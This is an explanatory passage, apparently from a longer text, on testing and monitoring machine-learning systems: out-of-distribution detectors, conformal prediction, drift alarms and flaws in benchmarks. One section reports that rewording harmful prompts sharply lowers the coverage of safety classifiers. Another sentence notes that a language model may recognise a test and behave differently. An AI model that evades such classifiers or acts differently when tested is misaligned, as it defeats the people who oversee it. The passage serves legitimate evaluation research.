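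Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known categories while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes facing this problem in a project that counted stream insects to measure pollution. The classifier was about 90% accurate on the 54 kinds of insect that entomologists had collected for it. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and stream samples also contain leaves and rubbish. By a simple estimate in 2011, a threshold that rejected 20% of the known insects would still have accepted 20% of the unknown ones. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable unless this problem was solved.

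### Three sources of uncertainty

A cat-or-dog classifier's prediction may be uncertain because the data are noisy, for example if a photograph is too blurred to tell which animal it shows. More training examples do not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. They do reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, such as having seen few dogs of a rare breed. A photograph of an aeroplane poses a different problem, because neither label is correct.

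To separate the first two, researchers often train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. They measure how widely each network spreads its probabilities with a quantity called entropy, H, here in bits:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy of the individual predictions represents noise, and the disagreement between them represents limited knowledge. The table applies this to two hypothetical networks.

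| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 50% cat | 50% cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare breed of dog | 100% cat | 0% cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | 99% cat | 99% cat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The aeroplane gets the lowest total, although both networks are bound to be wrong about it. Li and colleagues argue that more data of the familiar kind makes this worse. With more such data, the networks come to agree with one another, but unfamiliar objects still appear.

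Even uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from limited knowledge are hard to tell apart in practice. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that the measure meant for noise generally worked better on ordinary test data, as theory predicts, but the measure meant for limited knowledge did not show a similar advantage under distribution shift.

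### Score, threshold and fallback

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from the training data. A monitor computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold, which engineers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If an input does not pass, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person.

Three scores are common. The maximum softmax probability is simply the classifier's confidence, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input:

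$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the list of numbers z(x) that its last hidden layer produces. Engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually vary. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, and a large value suggests an unfamiliar input:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

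The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 2, and 16 when it is 0.5.

The energy score retains the size of the logits that softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k(x)}$$

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, compared with −12.3 for logits of 12 and 11.

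Dietterich explains that a new kind of object usually produces smaller logits because it activates fewer of the features an image classifier has learned for separating its known classes. The network therefore responds to the absence of familiar features, not to anything new in the picture. It would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because no feature responds to the wings, and it could wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree as unfamiliar.

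### How researchers measure a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC of the sepsis models. Here it is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

Dietterich reports an experiment with 80 known classes of small photographs and 20 unknown ones. Scoring images by their largest logit gave an AUROC of 0.72, and scoring them by maximum softmax probability gave 0.67. Two standard methods for finding outliers among the features scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. In a plot from a related experiment, training had moved the known classes away from the centre of the feature space, but most of the unknown images stayed near it. An outlier detector would not flag images there, which may explain the low scores.

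AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a system in use has only one, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs. This rate can be high even when the AUROC is high. For example, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 wrongly flags 43% of familiar inputs at that threshold.

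Papers often call this rate FPR@95, but the name can also mean something else. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. For scores that use only the logits, this share averaged more than 60% over 14 image classifiers, so the scores detected fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a language task, the same kind of score let through more than 95% of the sentence pairs from one outside dataset, so raising alarms at random would have done as well.

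### Why most alarms are false

Rare inputs make a monitor's alarms unreliable, just as a rare disease did for the test at two hospitals. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, which is much better than the results above. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs give these numbers:

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
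| Inputs | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

Engineers can require two monitors to agree before the system reacts. If their errors were independent, the pair would detect 90% of unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms on 0.25% of familiar ones. Of its alarms, 27% would be correct. But two monitors that use the same network's features will often be wrong about the same images. Checking several consecutive video frames has the same weakness, because the frames are nearly identical.

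A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if responding to them does little harm. With one correct alarm in 54, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when the harm prevented by a correct alarm is more than 54 times the harm caused by each response. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition where stopping on a motorway would not.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

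A network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that a monitor should aim to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. This approach, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, also avoids having to decide what counts as unfamiliar. For example, when they doubled the brightness of a set of test photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, but it is unclear whether the brightened photographs count as unfamiliar.

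To test the usual approach at its best, one study simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. The study paired 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two types of network. In most tests where the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the images were distorted or manipulated by an attacker, and it also rejected many correct answers.

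The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the researchers put into the tests. Where such inputs are rare, even a perfect novelty detector can miss most of the network's errors. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and always causes an error, and the network is wrong on 1% of the rest, 100,000 inputs produce 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 999 on familiar ones. The detector catches only the errors on unfamiliar inputs, so it misses 91% of the total.

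Jaeger and colleagues compared monitoring methods by the error rate among the predictions each one accepts, averaged over all thresholds. No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of shifts. Methods designed to detect novelty did best mainly when the new images were completely different from the training images, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals. They also found that earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high confidences to exactly 1. On one dataset, this rounding reduced the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.95 to 0.86.

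Newer work on monitoring has largely accepted the criticism. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft that land by camera, treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for error. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes the third kind for another camera-based landing system. Its monitor checks whether the internal representation contains the features the network's output normally relies on, and discards the prediction if they are missing.

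Novelty still matters for a safety argument. Hodge and colleagues point out that claims of safety hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), so the system needs to recognise when it has left that domain. A Chinese road sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. Even if the network reads it correctly, nobody has evidence that it will read the next Chinese sign correctly. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the ODD, but a novelty detector may usefully flag it. The detector does not help with a sign that appeared often in training but that the network failed to learn.

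### The limits of learning to detect the unknown

A detector has to learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can do this in every case. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, as when a dark image could show either a known vehicle or a new one. The best decision then depends on how common each is, but the training data contain no information about the new one. The researchers also proved that learning the boundary is impossible in some cases without overlap, and concluded that nobody should expect a universal detector.

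Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. But they show that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. They suggest that practical methods may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

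Their result counters the claim that detection is hopeless, but it is hard to apply to driving. Nobody knows τ for all the objects a car might encounter, and the number of examples the detector needs grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the detector needs an example in every interval of 0.1, two features require 100 examples and ten require 10 billion.

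Developers can also train the network with examples from outside the classes it is learning. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as other, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unrelated images improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. Large pretrained models do better because they have richer features. Even with the largest one tested, a simple classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two, though a more flexible classifier might have come closer.

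A developer cannot measure how well a detector works on unknown inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that engineers can determine the false-alarm rate from familiar data, but have no representative sample of unfamiliar data. They can quantify how much simpler checks catch. If half of a system's uses outside its intended scope occur because the car has left Germany, a position check that detects 99% of those cases catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, whatever the network does.

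### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, sets out the standard version. With 99 labelled examples that played no part in training, and a target of 90%, it works like this:

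1. For each example, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.
4. If the set is empty or contains more than one label, decline to answer.

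The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the sets will then be larger. It requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs. The prediction sets could contain the right label 95% of the time in clear weather and 45% in snow, and still meet a 90% target if a tenth of the images show snow. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks because the new scores no longer come from the same mixture as the old ones. If the object belongs to an unknown class, no set can contain the right label.

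In theory, importance weighting can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift. Leong tried an approximate version on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. The table shows how often the prediction sets contained the right label before and after a language model reworded the harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before | After | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
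| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four because the software that estimated the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimal weight. On a different shift, compressing the features to 32 numbers largely solved this and raised Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%. The experiment was a harsh test because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. This changed the mix of labels as well as the wording, and reweighting by input is not designed to correct for a change in the mix of labels.

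### Alarms for a change in the stream

A monitor can also look for a change across many inputs together. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference set, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big. For example, if 10% of the reference scores but 40% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the gap is at least 0.3.

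In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. Because the changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, the result shows that the monitor detects a large change in scores, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy.

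Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can be mistaken for a shift. When the traffic came from several sources, including creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor is also insensitive to small changes. In a simulation, it detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate with 4% of the traffic changed, but needed about 930 prompts. Both methods detect changes across many inputs, so neither would help a car that encounters a single strange object.

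### Estimating accuracy from alarms

Alarms can be useful in bulk even when each one is unreliable. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use them to estimate a network's accuracy in the field without new labels. They first correct the share of inputs that set off an alarm, t, for the detector's known errors:

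$$\hat{p}_{\text{shift}} = \frac{t - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of shifted inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 24% of all inputs, an estimated 20% have shifted. On one dataset, the network was correct on 93% of familiar images and roughly 25% of shifted ones. Its estimated accuracy in use would then be 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 79%, whereas an ordinary test on familiar images would still give 93%.

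Across five datasets the estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. They beat the ordinary test score when shifts were common, but generally not when shifts were rare, because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can then make the formula greatly overestimate how many inputs have shifted. Suppose engineers believe that a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the true rate is 6%. If the detector catches 95% of shifted inputs and one input in a thousand has shifted, the formula estimates that 1.2% of inputs have shifted, which is twelve times the true share.

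The method also relies on the next shift resembling those in the engineers' data. The accuracy of a network that outlines polyps in bowel images ranged from 33% to 74% across three outside collections, so no single figure describes accuracy on shifted inputs. The best detector also differed between datasets, and on one dataset no detector was much better than guessing.

### What a system can do after an alarm

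In a hospital, there is often time for a person to check a flagged input. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues calculated the cost of handing flagged bowel images to a clinician, using illustrative American prices: $635 when the network correctly detects a polyp, about $1,900 when a clinician steps in, and $6,735 when the network misses a polyp. Using the network without alarms cost more than sending every case to a clinician once about 40% of images differed from the training data. Adding alarms raised that threshold to about 90%.

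A moving car has less time. It can slow down, keep a greater distance or rely on a sensor that does not depend on the uncertain network, then resume normal driving if the alarm turns out to be false. Stopping in a live lane is itself hazardous, so the car needs to find a safer place first. Asking a person helps only if the person answers correctly, and the remote assistant in Waymo's January 2026 incident in Austin did not.

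A robot can switch to a second set of learned behaviours when continuing may be unsafe. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes such a system for robots that learn by trial and error, for instance to plug in a USB connector. Before each movement, a monitor estimates the risk of a safety violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a recovery policy moves the robot to a safer position. This reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with systems that switch based on predicted risk alone. The system does not guarantee safety, because both the monitor and the recovery policy learned from limited data. The recovery policy learned from people steering the robot away from near-failures, so in a situation unlike any of those, its movements may be no safer than the ones they replace.

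## What a test set can and cannot show

Developers measure a monitor's error rates, like a network's accuracy, on held-out data. Suppose a detector finds 9,880 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, a score of 98.8%. If these people are independent draws from the population the car will meet, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.988 \times 0.012}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0011$$

so the detector's true average is probably within about 0.2 percentage points of 98.8%.

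This margin covers only the random variation from sampling the test set. A larger test set shrinks it, but does not correct for test images that nearly repeat the training images, wrong labels, or an average that leaves out what matters for safety. Researchers often leave out even this margin. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 26 reported error bars.

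### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that the test data share information with the training data, so a network can score well by remembering. It happens easily with video. If developers assign frames to the two sets at random, almost every test frame has a nearly identical frame in the training set. Putting all frames from a recording in the same set prevents this, but recordings in different sets may still show the same street.

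*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap for networks that map the road from a car's sensors. In Argoverse 2, a widely used dataset, about 42% of test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. The dataset's creators had separated the recordings by time, which suits the detection of cars and people because they move. Lanes don't move, so the correct map of a place is nearly the same in both sets. Suppose a network is right at 95% of the places in its training data and 60% of new ones (both figures are invented). Its test score would be 0.42 × 95% + 0.58 × 60%, or about 75%, although its accuracy on unfamiliar roads is only 60%. Abrecht and colleagues point to a simple precaution in Cityscapes, another driving dataset, where each city is assigned to a single set.

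Language models learn from text collected across the web, which may include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, recount a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. The same comparison works for any newer model if the questions are dated. Outsiders often have few other ways to check for contamination. According to a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, the developers of only 9 out of 30 models had reported how far their training and test data overlapped.

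Information can also leak when developers never see the test data, because they use the test scores to choose which models to keep. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their developers test each one on the same 1,000 images. The standard error of each score is 0.95 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the best model will appear to be about 92.4% accurate. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

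### Wrong labels

A wrong label in a test set turns a correct answer into an error. For a yes-or-no task, let a be the network's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a network with a true accuracy of 99% scores 94.1%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%.

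Labelling errors can also inflate a network's test score. If the same annotators overlooked people sitting on the kerb in both the training and the test images, a network that has learned to ignore such people is scored as correct when it misses them.

In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, a model receives a description of a problem in a real program and writes a fix, which must pass a set of automated tests that serve as the label. Some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions were ambiguous, so in 2024 experts reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and the review produced a curated set of 500, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Faults remained, and OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently.

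Checking only the problems that a strong model fails finds faulty problems efficiently, but it overstates how common they are in the whole set. Suppose 25 of 500 problems have tests that no correct fix can pass. Those 25 make up 10% of the failures of a model that fails 250 problems, and half of the failures of a model that fails 50. Errors in a test set therefore matter most at high scores, where developers compare their best models.

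OpenAI encouraged others to switch to a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

### Averages that hide subgroups

The detector that finds 98.8% of pedestrians may do much worse on some groups of them. In the invented example below, 50 of the 10,000 people in the test set use wheelchairs.

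| | People in the test | Found by the detector | Found by an updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians | 9,950 | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Wheelchair users are 0.5% of the people but about 17% of those the original detector misses. Even if it missed all 50 of them, its overall score would still be 98.5%. The update halves the detection rate for wheelchair users but raises the overall score, so a developer who looked only at the last row would release it.

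A test set can hide poor performance on a subgroup that nobody thought to check. Eriksson and colleagues describe a network that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the network had learned to detect the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A diagnosis is most useful for patients without a drain, since doctors have already found the problem in the others.

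### Metrics that ignore severity

The F1 score treats missed objects and false alarms alike, even though missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily have different consequences. A detector that finds 90 of 100 pedestrians with no false alarms has an F1 score of 94.7. A detector that finds all 100 but raises 11 false alarms has almost the same score, 94.8.

Position and timing matter too. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing the road rather than standing on the pavement. Abrecht and colleagues observe that nearby objects usually matter more than distant ones, and that a correct detection that arrives too late is no better than a wrong one. Weighting every miss equally can therefore also make a network look less safe than it is, if most of the objects it misses are too far away to affect the car.

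Tests of language models have a similar weakness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those include a justification for the levels they use.

Pass rates also leave out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

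| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper's figures for the last two rows, about 11,500 and 1,200, do not follow from its formula. All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the expected number of failures varies 800-fold. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as hard to refuse as real ones, and it does not account for severity. Eleven harmful answers about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of unwanted sexual stories.

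### Scores that do not measure the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept it is meant to measure, such as safe driving or reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of the concept, so a reliable test is not necessarily valid.

Many researchers test driving networks in an "open loop". They give the network a recording of a human drive and measure the distance between its planned path and the person's. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that this distance is limited evidence of safe driving. A plan that passes a cyclist with half a metre less room than the human driver left has the same error as a plan that leaves half a metre more. The recording also follows the human's path whatever the network plans,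 so the test never requires the network to recover from its own mistakes. A closed-loop simulator can test recovery because the scene changes with the network's steering, although simulated road users may not behave like real ones.

Researchers can partly check validity by comparing benchmarks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both as grounds for trusting that a group of benchmarks measures one ability.

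Many safety benchmarks do not clearly separate safety from general capability. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which scores on several popular safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Part of this correlation may reflect real gains in safety, since a more knowledgeable model can give fewer false answers. But a developer could also present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety while specific hazards remained.

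### Underspecification

Even if a test set has none of these faults, two networks with the same score on it can behave differently in use, because many models fit the training and test data well and the data do not determine which one training will produce. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

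They illustrate it with two models of an epidemic. In the first, each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays infectious for ten days on average. In the second, each infects 0.5 others a day but recovers after about three days on average. (The numbers are illustrative.) Cases initially grow by about 20% a day in both models, so they fit early case counts equally well. But without intervention, the disease eventually infects about 94% of the population in the first model and 68% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not help choose between the models.

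The neural network that training produces can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two copies picked at random differ on average by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.7 on pixelated ones. The ordinary test scores don't show which copies handle pixelation better.

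The medical results were similar. Networks that graded eye disease equally well on images from familiar cameras differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training. Networks that classified skin conditions equally well overall differed in accuracy on particular skin types. In the journal version, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) distinguish this problem from a structural mismatch between the training data and the world, which is the usual explanation for failures after deployment. A mismatch would affect all copies of a network alike, but here some copies do better than others because of differences the developers did not choose.

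Later work suggests that the size of the problem depends on the kind of shift. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many models on several datasets and found that accuracy under distribution shift usually rose with accuracy on the ordinary test. The relationship was much weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from other hospitals. Developers of large language models can rarely repeat the 50-seed experiment because each training run is so expensive. They release one of the models that their procedure could have produced, and do not know how different the others would have been.

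### Six assumptions behind an accuracy score

Someone deciding whether to use a model wants to know what will happen when it joins a larger system of people and machines. Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions that reduce this question to an accuracy score, and eight gaps those assumptions leave. The last column applies each to the pedestrian detector.

| Assumption | Gaps | A question it leaves out |
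|---|---|---|
| Only consequences matter | Provenance of the model, social responsibilities | Did the people in the training images consent? |
| Predictions and correct answers can stand for the whole context | The wider system, differences in interpretation | Does the car brake in time after a detection? |
| Evaluators can ignore the input once the model has made its prediction | Separate analyses of groups and situations | Was the missed person crossing the road? |
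| Numbers can express all effects, and evaluators can average them | Harms and benefits that have no common scale | Can shorter journeys make up for an injury? |
| All failures are equivalent | Unequal harms and benefits | Is missing a person as bad as braking for a shadow? |
| The test data are valid | Changes in the data after testing | Do the test scenes still look like the road? |

More careful evaluations usually drop only some of these assumptions. For instance, researchers who test a network in fog no longer assume that ordinary test data match the world, but they may still count all errors equally. Fairness studies often compare results across groups but still assume that the test data match the world.

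A held-out test from the same distribution as the training data suits a paper that compares two training methods, a purpose Hutchinson and colleagues call learner-centric evaluation. They do not claim that researchers are wrong to use accuracy. The problem arises when a developer takes a score from such a paper as evidence about an application. Their survey covers academic papers, so it does not show how often carmakers or hospitals do this.

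### How common the faults are

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks, written from 2014 to 2024 and mostly from 2023 or later. They sort the criticisms into nine groups. Some concern the tests themselves: poor data and documentation, weak construct validity, narrow scope, and models that become too capable for the test. Others concern the people who make and use the tests, including commercial incentives, gaming, neglect of social context, and the habit of choosing a benchmark because others use it. The last group covers unforeseen risks. In medicine, for example, a comparison of existing benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed found none for the tasks they requested most urgently.

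The reviewers looked for papers whose main purpose was criticism, so their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides counts. Its 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that define the concept they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
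| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Benchmarks that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks that offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Many benchmarks take their questions from whatever source is convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good score on it does not predict how the model will handle large numbers.

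These counts describe good practice rather than validity. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lacks several recommended safeguards, and models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues still judge it generally valid for school mathematics, though less clearly for "logical reasoning". When two of their reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

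Auditing a benchmark is also difficult. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) applied eligibility checks to validity audits of five benchmarks with two language models. None of the ten combinations of benchmark and model supported a firm conclusion that the benchmark was valid or invalid, in three cases because nobody had validated the scoring method.

### Remedies and what they miss

**Sliced tests** report a separate score for each subgroup or condition. They would expose the failure with wheelchair users but not measure it precisely, because 30 detections out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Smaller slices increase this uncertainty, and rare failures need far more data. Many combinations of conditions will have no test images. Testing many slices also produces false leads. If a model performs equally well on 100 slices, about five will look significantly different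 by chance at the usual 5% level. Slicing also requires someone to label the attribute first, which nobody had done for the chest drains.

**Stress tests** examine behaviour that an ordinary test set does not constrain. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: scoring subgroups separately, testing on shifted data such as pixelated images, and changing one feature of an input to check whether the output responds as it should. For example, changing a pedestrian's coat should not affect a detector's output. Datanami (2020) quotes their advice to base such tests on the requirements of each application instead of standardising on particular benchmarks. They also concede that covering the potential failures well is "a major challenge", as quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. Current practice is far from such coverage. Yu and colleagues found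 that 170 of their 210 safety benchmarks test only for risks that the designers knew and defined in advance.

**Severity-weighted metrics** count dangerous errors more heavily. People have to agree on the weights, and large weights make the result noisy. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test objects are directly in front of the car and each counts 1,000 times as much as any other. The whole test is then about as informative as 72 equally weighted objects, by the effective sample size formula used with importance weighting. Developers can reduce this noise by collecting many more scenes with objects close ahead, if they know which scenes are dangerous.

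**Sealed test sets** stay hidden from developers, and the organisers can limit how often anyone submits a model. These measures protect against memorised answers and against choosing models by their test scores. They do not make the data representative or the labels correct, nor do they help if a language model recognises a test and behaves differently. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question, because overall scores provide too little evidence of validity. One compromise is to publish some questions and seal the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard sealed ones, it has probably seen the public ones.

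### When the ranking is right and the score is wrong

The best argument for standard benchmarks is that developers often need to know only which of two models is better. A fault that affects every model alike doesn't change their order. Random label errors, for instance, lower the scores of both models but leave the better one ahead. Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set supports this argument, since models scored lower on it but their ranking hardly changed. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that reusing a test set need not lead developers to choose the wrong model, although the scores may be unreliable.

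This defence is strong for broad comparisons between models that differ substantially. It is weaker when a fault favours one model, for instance when only that model saw the test questions during training. It also fails when models make different trade-offs, as with the updated detector that finds more people overall but fewer wheelchair users. Benchmarks for the same ability can also rank models differently, which *BenchBrowser* (2026) traces to choices about scoring rules, the framing of questions and the scope of the concept.

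A researcher choosing a training method needs only a correct ranking of the methods. An engineer deciding whether a car may drive without a human needs to know how often it will fail on the roads where it will be used, because even the best of several detectors may miss too many people.

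## How much testing would show that a failure is rare

The most important failures are often too rare to appear in a test. A test without failures still puts an upper limit on how common they can be, and that limit depends on the length of the test.

### The rule of three

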